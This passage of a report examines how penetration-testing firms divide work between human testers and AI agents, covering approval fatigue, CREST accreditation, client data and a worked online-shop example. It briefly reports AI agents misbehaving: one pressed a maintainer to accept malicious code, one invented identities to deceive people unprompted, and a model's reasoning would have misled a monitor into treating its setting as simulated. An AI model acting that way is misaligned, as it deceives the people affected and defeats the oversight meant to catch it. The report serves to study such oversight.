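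These findings strengthen Noumi and colleagues' case for software that checks every request against the scope before it runs. Such a check keeps up with the agent and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring for the same reason. A person still has to decide what the software should allow, and the check can't predict whether a permitted action will crash an old server.

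### Approving every step

One way to keep a person in control is to require approval for each step. The objection is that someone who approves hundreds of harmless steps soon approves them without reading, as in ZeroThreat's example of a tired developer at two in the morning.

In the AnonVul experiments, one agent took 238 turns on a single application within an hour. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each turn would need about two hours, so they would fall behind the agent and be under pressure to hurry. If only one of those turns were dangerous, the approver might see a hundred or more harmless requests before reaching it.

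There is little direct evidence about how quickly people who approve requests during penetration tests lose concentration. In AISI's incident, a maintainer turned down malicious code even though an agent was applying pressure, which shows that a person can be an effective barrier. But the maintainer was judging one proposed change in public and had time to examine it, which is much easier than noticing a single bad request late in a long night of good ones.

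Approvers may also have to rely on the agent's own explanation of what a step is for, which can mislead a rested approver as easily as a tired one. Anthropic found that monitors looking for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Its live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably, but Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. A human approver should at least see the exact action and its target, taken from the request itself and not from the agent's summary.

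Approval fatigue is a good reason not to require approval for every step, but the test still needs someone in authority. CBEST's control group approves a plan, hears regular reports and can halt the test. XBOW recommends human approval only for higher-risk steps. A person making a handful of decisions a day can reasonably think about each one.

### What threat-led testers allow

Companies that run threat-led tests are keeping AI under close control. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a CREST study of 26 such companies, published in November. Of these, 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting and assessment. None of the eleven regulated providers that answered questions about who may carry out the testing allows AI to do so autonomously, but one commercial provider does.

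In the same study, 62% of respondents said that autonomous testing actions need explicit client approval. Respondents were choosing the uses that most clearly required approval, so the other 38% may also have thought it desirable for autonomous testing.

Individual testers are just as cautious. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) reports that in a September survey by Cobalt, 98% of testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, said that this 2% "probably aren't the best pen testers".

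Both surveys show what testers are willing to permit, but not that autonomous testing would be unlawful or would fail. The 11 regulated providers are a small group, and companies have good reason to appear careful to the body that accredits them. Cobalt also has a commercial interest in caution. Since agents can already carry out such attacks in simulations, the testers' reluctance may have as much to do with control as with the agents' skill.

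### When approval changes the result

Delays for approval can distort a threat-led test by giving the defenders more time to respond. Suppose an agent could take over a bank's network in five hours, and the security team would need eight hours to detect it and shut it out. If the agent has to stop 12 times and wait half an hour each time, the attack takes 11 hours and the team catches it. The bank would then think it was safe from an attack that could have succeeded without the delays.

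Delay can also help the attacker, because activity spread over a longer period may be harder to notice. Testers have to judge the effect case by case, and CREST recommends that they record any change to the test conditions and consider how it affects their conclusions.

CBEST involves a similar compromise, since its testing phase lasts about 14 weeks and real attackers may spend months preparing. If the testers are making slow progress, the firm can give them a "leg up" to the next stage of the attack, and the report has to mention it. Testers could similarly log approval delays, with times, so that the firm can estimate how long the attack would have taken without the delays.

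Supervision is even harder when the test is secret. Only the control group may know that a CBEST test is happening, and telling the security team counts as manipulating the process. The university's arrangement, in which IT staff knew about the test, would therefore break the rules. Someone in the control group would have to watch the agent instead, but the group is small and senior, and its members are unlikely to do so all night. This makes limits that software can enforce even more important in these tests.

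### Sending client data to a model

An agent can break a client's confidentiality without attacking anything out of scope. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the output of every tool the agent runs, which may include passwords and customer records.

In the CREST study, 92% of respondents said that submitting client information to outside AI services needs explicit client approval. Far fewer said this about autonomous actions. Testing companies may worry more about data because they already send it to AI services, while few let AI attack by itself.

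CBEST requires testers to remove personal information and details such as server names from reports before even the regulator sees them. An agent that uses an outside model would send the same details, unredacted, to a company with no part in the test. A client therefore needs to know where the model's provider processes and stores the data, how long it keeps the data, whether it trains models on it, and who else has access.

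A testing company could avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but those models are some months behind the strongest ones. So the client has to choose between a stronger simulated attacker and tighter control of its data. That decision requires authority over the data but very little hacking skill.

### Imitating staff

Some tests deceive employees as well as attacking computers, and cloned voices can make the deception much more convincing. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* describes a reported $108 million fraud against the Italian private bank Fideuram, which began with a message in the chief executive's name and continued with a call in an AI imitation of a lawyer's voice. At the password-manager company LastPass, an employee reported a similar approach. A bank has good reason to test whether its own staff would fall for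 such an approach or report it.

The client can consent to an attack on its systems, but the employee who answers the phone has not agreed to be deceived, and asking beforehand would spoil the test. Testers can, and should, get permission in advance from anyone whose voice they want to copy. According to Pogorelec, impersonation needs justification, authorisation and safeguards in proportion to the possible intrusion or harm. By that standard, a call about an urgent payment is easier to justify than one in the voice of an employee's frightened child, even if the second would work better. The client should also decide beforehand not to punish anyone who falls for the call.

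A cloned voice often isn't necessary. A human tester with an ordinary voice can check whether staff follow a rule to ring back on a known number before making a payment. Using a clone also tests whether a familiar voice persuades people to skip the rule. That may be worth testing because fraudsters rely on it, but the benefit is smaller than people might expect from such a dramatic technique.

Agents may also deceive people without being asked. AISI's agent invented identities although nobody had instructed it to, and AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid this. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by treating any attempt to deceive people as unsafe activity. A client that does want its staff deceived could have a person approve each target and script, listen to the calls, and end them if necessary. There would be few enough calls for someone to monitor each one.

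## How to divide an assessment between people and agents

A person can follow every call in a deception exercise, but an agent testing an online shop may send thousands of requests in a night. The client and the testing firm therefore have to decide how much control a person keeps over each kind of action, and how that person uses the time the agent saves.

### Levels of control

A person can do the work while the agent advises, as testers did with the original PentestGPT. The agent can also do the work itself but stop for approval before each risky step, as XBOW recommends. Or it can act freely within limits that software enforces, and a person reviews the results afterwards.

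| Arrangement | The person's time grows with | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent advises | Every action in the test | An agent doing harm by itself | A person following bad advice, and slow coverage |
| A person approves risky steps | The number of risky steps | Damage that nobody can undo | Harm from a step that nobody classed as risky |
| The agent works within fixed limits | The number of findings to review | An agent leaving its scope while nobody is watching | Harm from a permitted action, which a later review can't reverse |

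Suppose a test takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them risky, and produces 12 findings. Someone who carries out every action on the agent's advice, at a minute each, works for about 17 hours. Approving only the risky actions, at five minutes each, takes under two hours, and checking the findings, at 25 minutes each, takes another five. Fixed limits remove the approvals, but setting them and making sure they hold may take three hours. Approval therefore takes slightly less time for a single test, but if the client repeats the test every week, the limits save time overall by the second run.

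One test can use all three arrangements. The choice for each action depends mainly on whether somebody could undo a mistake and whether software can check the result. An agent can attack a copy of a system within fixed limits, because the testers can restore the copy. Changing a real customer's order needs a person's approval. Someone at the client should decide what a refund policy means, and the agent can help by pointing out cases the policy doesn't cover.

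*Agentic AI Pen Testing* (Kaplan, 2026) divides the work by skill instead. It assigns agents to mapping systems, checking for known faults and sorting duplicates, while people lead on business-logic abuse, permission flaws, attacks that depend on precise timing, and reproducing exploits. Parts of this division already look out of date. Software can reproduce many exploits without a person, and ABSENTIA found 19 of 30 permission flaws once it worked through an application route by route. Any division by skill will need to change as models improve. A division based on what can be undone should last longer, because a more capable agent doesn't make a lost order easier to recover.

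### When a pair finds more than either alone

Suppose a person finds a flaw with probability h and an agent finds it with probability a. If the two efforts are independent, meaning that one's failure doesn't change the other's chance of success, both miss the flaw with probability (1 − h)(1 − a). At least one of them finds it with probability

P(found) = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

If a person finds a flaw with probability h = 0.4 and an agent finds it with probability a = 0.5, independently of each other, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the agent finds everything the person finds, the probability stays at 0.5 and the person adds nothing. If they never find the same flaw, it is 0.9. In general, it is h + a minus the probability that both find the flaw, so the gain depends on how much their findings overlap.

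Even if the person and the agent never see each other's work, their findings may not be independent, because some flaws may be easy for both. The illustrative figures below split the flaws into two equal groups. In both cases, the person finds 40% of all the flaws and the agent finds 50%.

| Case | One half of the flaws | The other half | Found by the pair overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same flaws are easy for both | Person 0.7, agent 0.9, pair 0.97 | Person 0.1, agent 0.1, pair 0.19 | 0.58 |
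| Each is strong where the other is weak | Person 0.7, agent 0.1, pair 0.73 | Person 0.1, agent 0.9, pair 0.91 | 0.82 |

A client who knows only the two success rates can't tell which case applies. So hiring the tester with the highest success rate may be a mistake if a slightly weaker tester looks in places the agent neglects.

The client could also spend the money on a second agent run. Two independent runs that each found half the flaws would together find 75%, more than the person and one run. But runs of the same agent tend to fail in the same places, as Yang and colleagues saw when they repeated failed attempts on AnonVul. Different agents overlapped less there, so a person has to add more than a different agent would, for instance by finding flaws no agent recognises or learning facts no agent can reach.

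To some extent, people and agents miss different weaknesses. On the university network that Lin and colleagues tested, Tester 2 found the four weaknesses that ARTEMIS missed, while ARTEMIS broke into an old Dell server that all ten people had given up on. A client using both would have learned of all five. But this pair was picked after seeing the results, and a pair chosen in advance might not do as well.

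Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a similar contrast in speed for CAI, Alias Robotics' open-source agent. On 54 capture-the-flag challenges, the agent needed nine minutes for the reverse-engineering tasks (working out what a program does without its source code), while human experts needed nearly five days. The experts were about twice as fast at cryptography, but the agent did that work for about $2 in model fees, compared with $60 of human labour. A client could reasonably use the agent for both kinds of task and save the person's time for challenges the agent can't solve. The figures date from 2025 and come from the company that makes the agent.

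### Trials of people working with agents

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing people alone, agents alone and the two together on the same penetration test. Lin and colleagues tested people and agents separately. The closest substitutes are hacking contests, which use small puzzles with clear right answers.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest in which teams had to use language models but could choose how. In 2025, the 17 teams that steered a model by hand solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two that built autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three hybrid teams that combined both methods averaged 7.7. This order is consistent with people and agents doing best together, but the autonomous and hybrid groups had only five teams between them, too few to establish it. Teams chose their own method, so the strongest students may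 have been the ones able to build an agent. The scoring also gave bonus credit for autonomous approaches, and no team worked without AI.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Meanwhile, the researchers ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model fees.

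Most teams with an assistant therefore did worse than an agent working alone. As the contest went on, teams handed whole tasks to the assistant, and poor prompts and missing context held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The formula for combined detection doesn't apply here because it assumes two separate efforts. When a person directs every step, there is only one effort, and a bad instruction can make the agent miss a flaw it would have found on its own.

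Professional testers might direct an agent better than the 41 participants, 34 of whom were undergraduates and 17 of whom had never entered such a contest. The second-place result also came from the best of 12 combinations, and a client would have to choose one beforehand. Tang and colleagues found that some challenges were hard for people but manageable for agents, and others were the reverse. They propose "pair hacking", in which the agent does most of the work by itself and people occasionally steer it and verify its results. The proposal still needs a test because their contest did not include such a pair.

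A proper trial would assign testers at random to the three arrangements, give each the same applications and time, and count false alarms and human hours as well as flaws. If agents alone found half the flaws and pairs found 70%, the trial would need roughly 93 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AnonVul's 132 flaws would be enough. The trial would also need many testers, because the results of 93 attempts by one person would mostly reflect that person's skill.

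### An online shop, from scoping to report

This example and its numbers are invented. A shop sells furniture online. Support staff handle complaints, warehouse staff handle deliveries and returns, and finance managers approve large refunds. The owner wants to know whether a customer or an employee could steal money through refunds. The testing firm assigns one tester and an agent, and the shop gives them the source code and an account in each role.

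The tester first meets for two hours with the head of finance, the support manager and the lead developer, who know different parts of the business. Together they write down the rules.

| Rule | Who supplies it | What the agent tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | Head of finance | Orders with discounts, gift cards and several partial refunds |
| Support staff may refund up to $100. Above that, a finance manager who didn't request the refund must approve it | Head of finance | Amounts on both sides of the limit, and managers approving their own requests |
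| Warehouse staff see addresses but not payment details | Lead developer | Every page and data request, from a warehouse account |
| A refund for a return waits until the warehouse logs the goods, except for items under $20, which customers may keep | Support manager | Refunds before and after logging, on both sides of $20 |

The $20 exception isn't written down anywhere. Support staff adopted it because collecting a cheap lamp costs more than the lamp is worth. If the support manager hadn't mentioned it, the agent would have reported correct refunds as flaws.

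The agent then reads the code, uses the shop in each role and drafts more rules for the three to correct. It also asks whether two $60 refunds on one order count as a single $120 refund, which nobody at the shop had decided before. The head of finance says they do, and the developer suspects the software treats them separately. The agent has found a likely flaw before attacking anything, but only the client could decide the rule.

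Next, the tester and the developer agree on what the agent may do. Most of the attacks take place on a copy of the shop with invented customers and no real payments.

| Action | Control |
| --- | --- |
| Attacking the copy | The agent acts alone, and the developer can restore the copy |
| Reading public pages of the live shop | The agent acts alone, and software caps the rate of requests |
| Placing an order, making a refund or changing a permission on the live shop | The tester approves each action, and the head of finance also approves anything that moves real money |
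| Trying a discovered password on another system | The tester checks the scope and then approves or refuses |
| Contacting real customers or the payment company's systems | Software blocks it |

The tester needs only a few live refunds, made on their own order, to confirm that the copy behaves like the real shop.

The agent works for 30 hours over two nights, and the tester doesn't look at its results until they have tested for eight hours themselves. This is somewhat inefficient, because the tester may find things the agent has already reported. But it keeps the two efforts separate and prevents a long list of findings from influencing where the tester looks.

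The agent drafts 18 findings. A separate program repeats each one from a fresh start and rejects five. The tester reviews those five and restores one, which failed only because a test account had expired. Two of the remaining 14 are duplicates. The support manager recognises another two as intended behaviour, including an early refund for regular customers at Christmas that nobody remembered in the meeting, and adds them to the written rules. That leaves ten real flaws, among them a gift-card order that pays back more than the customer spent.

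Working separately, the tester finds four flaws, two of which are also on the agent's list. The tester learns of one of the other two by talking to support staff, who borrow a manager's login when she is on holiday. Borrowing the login defeats the rule that two people must approve a large refund, even though the software works as its developers intended.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. The agent found two of the tester's four flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of what is there. Since it found ten in all, the shop may have about 20, and the two of them have found 12:

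estimated total = agent's flaws × tester's flaws ÷ flaws found by both = 10 × 4 ÷ 2 = 20

The estimate is very unstable at this size. One more shared flaw would have lowered it to 13, and one fewer would have raised it to 40. It is also probably too low, because the same flaws are likely to be easy for both. Even so, it is a useful warning to a client who might otherwise think the 12 findings are all the flaws there are.

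The tester now reads the agent's list and looks for findings that are more serious in combination. One finding, which the agent rated minor, is that employees who change jobs keep their old permissions until they log out. The tester remembers from the meeting that warehouse and finance staff swap jobs at Christmas, and asks the agent whether one person could request a refund in one role and approve it in the other. The attack works on the copy, because the shop checks that the requester and approver have different job titles, when it should check that they are different people. This thirteenth finding is the most serious, and discovering it took both the agent's work and a fact from the meeting.

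The tester and the developer then rate the findings together, because the developer knows the system. When models examined AISI's own live systems, they found real critical flaws, which AISI has since fixed. But an engineer who knew the code reviewed the findings from source-code analysis and found that many were less serious than the models had reported or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises that AISI had made on purpose.

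The hours might compare with those of an ordinary five-day test as follows.

| Tester's work | Ordinary test | Shared test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping and writing down the rules | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Test accounts, limits and ways to stop the agent | 1 | 3 |
| Testing by hand | 27 | 8 |
| Directing the agent and following its leads | 0 | 5 |
| Approving actions and answering the agent's questions | 0 | 2 |
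| Checking findings | 2 | 6 |
| Severity and report | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 34 |

The six hours saved are worth $360 at the $60 an hour Lin and colleagues use. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour on the Zero Energy range, so at that rate 30 agent hours would cost about $330. The shop's own staff also spend longer in meetings. The shared test therefore costs about as much as the ordinary one but covers more ground. A client who wants a cheaper test could drop some of the tester's separate work, but would then lose the estimate and possibly the borrowed login.

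The tester signs the report, which names the models and versions, the company that hosted them, and the client data that company received. For each finding, the report records whether the agent or the tester found it, how software confirmed it, and who judged its severity. An appendix lists the approvals and refusals with their times, any requests the software blocked, and any tasks the model's safeguards refused. The report also separates the areas where the agent looked and found nothing from those it never reached, because a client could easily mistake an unexamined area for one with no findings.

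### What CREST requires and what firms do

The testing industry now has an optional standard for this kind of work. On 28 July, CREST made two additions to its accreditation standards (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7, on responsible AI use, covers how a company governs and oversees AI and what it tells clients. Annex B covers the use of AI in penetration tests and, according to the CREST website, aims for that use to be "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised". To see the detailed requirements, a client has to complete a form, and CREST then emails the standards.

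CREST's nine principles, last updated in May, are more specific, and the new requirements build on them. Firms should tell clients about any AI use that could affect the service or client data, including whether that data may train a model. They should keep records that somebody else could review. Competent people should oversee AI activities, "including autonomous or semi-autonomous activities", and step in where necessary, and technical controls should keep the AI to its authorised purpose. An agent can still work within fixed limits under these principles, and the invented shop test would meet most of them. But firms should also keep a fallback where practical, and the shop test has no plan for a model that becomes unavailable halfway through. In a small firm, the fallback is probably the tester doing more by hand.

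The nine principles cover how a firm works, but they don't measure how many flaws it misses. A firm could follow all nine and still overlook the Christmas refund problem. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a firm handles data and supervision carefully, but to learn how well the firm's agent finds flaws, a client has to ask for the agent's results on systems with known flaws.

Ten firms had passed by early September, six weeks after the launch. More than 50 members had already started the process when it opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They may have passed quickly because they already worked carefully or because the requirements are not very demanding.

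Two of them have described what accreditation means for their work. Kucinic, a vice president at Packetlabs, writes in *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity* that people drive 95% of the firm's testing. Testers supervise the AI directly, and client data stays out of public AI services. The firm writes these commitments into its contracts so that clients can enforce them. Solusec (2026) says that assessors check whether a firm keeps a qualified person directing and validating the work. Both firms sell human testing and so have reason to emphasise it, and a firm that relied mostly on agents might describe the standard differently.

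Most firms still use AI mainly for advice and paperwork. In CREST's March survey, 47% used it for reporting, 44% for scanning and listing what is on a network, and 9% for autonomous testing. Packetlabs' *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments* adds that firms still rely heavily on experienced people for exploitation and moving through a network. Firms use general chatbots more than specialised testing platforms because they doubt the platforms' reliability and find the results hard to audit.

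This pattern reflects the harm a mistake could do more than the limits of the agents. A tester can correct a badly drafted paragraph before the client reads it, but a bad exploit may take down a server. Testing on a copy, as at the shop, would make many exploits nearly as safe as drafting, so firms could give agents more of that work without trusting them on live systems. This would not help with large corporate networks, which nobody can copy faithfully.

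Pogorelec reports that 65% of threat-led testing providers expect AI to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year. Of the providers already using AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% say it has made the imitation more accurate and realistic, though they are judging their own work. CREST warns that biases in a model can produce generic attack patterns, which would make it harder to tell one attacker from another. A person still has to check that each technique is one the chosen attacker would use. CREST has yet to publish its AI requirements for threat-led tests.

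Clients shouldn't expect lower prices soon. Jones reports that some firms have cut preparation and reporting from weeks to days, but that many use the time saved to test more deeply and widely. These firms also have to pay for developers and review systems.

### How new testers will learn

The work that firms hand to AI first is often the work that beginners start with. Junior testers learn what normal networks look like by scanning many of them, and learn to explain weaknesses by writing them up. Firms have little commercial reason to pay a junior for work that an agent does in minutes, but in ten years they may need people who can tell when the agent is wrong.

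In the invented shop test, testing by hand fell from 27 hours to eight. Someone who worked on 20 such tests a year would get 160 hours of practice instead of 540, and would need more than three years to get the practice that one year used to provide. Working with an agent may also teach something, so the loss in learning is probably smaller than the drop in hours.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who expect people to become supervisors, acknowledge the problem and compare it with aviation and medicine, where automation can make the job harder because operators must remain able to take over a system they rarely control. They also think agents make expertise that once took years of apprenticeship available at almost no cost. But the supervisor in the shop test had to see that a minor finding about permissions mattered, and the contest results suggest that knowledge still helps people use AI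 well. Supervisors would need much less training only if agents fully replaced that expertise.

In Tang and colleagues' contest, the more expert participants gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results. Beginners often repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. However, some participants with little or no relevant knowledge used the assistant to learn the concepts they needed and solved challenges they could not otherwise have solved. Eight of the ten highest scorers had entered two contests or fewer, but nearly all of them rated their own subject knowledge as at least intermediate. Knowledge seems to have mattered more than contest experience, and people can gain some of it from the assistant.

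*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) also reports an encouraging result. The CAI agent helped a beginner with no penetration testing experience get started by providing a structured way to learn. The study covers only the start of learning, while the AI is helping. A firm also needs to know what the learner can do when the AI is wrong, and no published study appears to follow junior testers for long enough to find out.

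Firms can keep some of this practice for juniors while still using agents. The client already needs some hours of separate testing before anyone reads the agent's findings, and a junior can do that work. The second opinion will be weaker, though. If a junior finds a flaw with probability 0.2, where an experienced tester would manage 0.4, the formula gives the junior and the agent together a 60% chance of finding it instead of 70%. A client might accept that on a routine test but not on a payments system. Juniors can also reproduce the agent's findings by hand before reading its evidence, which teaches them the technique and checks the result.

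Accreditation could encourage firms to keep their testers in practice. The NCSC requires firms in its scheme to perform tests regularly, which keeps the firm in practice but not necessarily each person in it. Under CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, a firm's staff don't need CREST qualifications, because assessors consider their skills, experience and any qualifications they hold. Assessors could also ask whether the people who supervise agents have recently carried out a test by hand. Without such a requirement, a firm that pays to train juniors may lose them to a competitor that doesn't, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.
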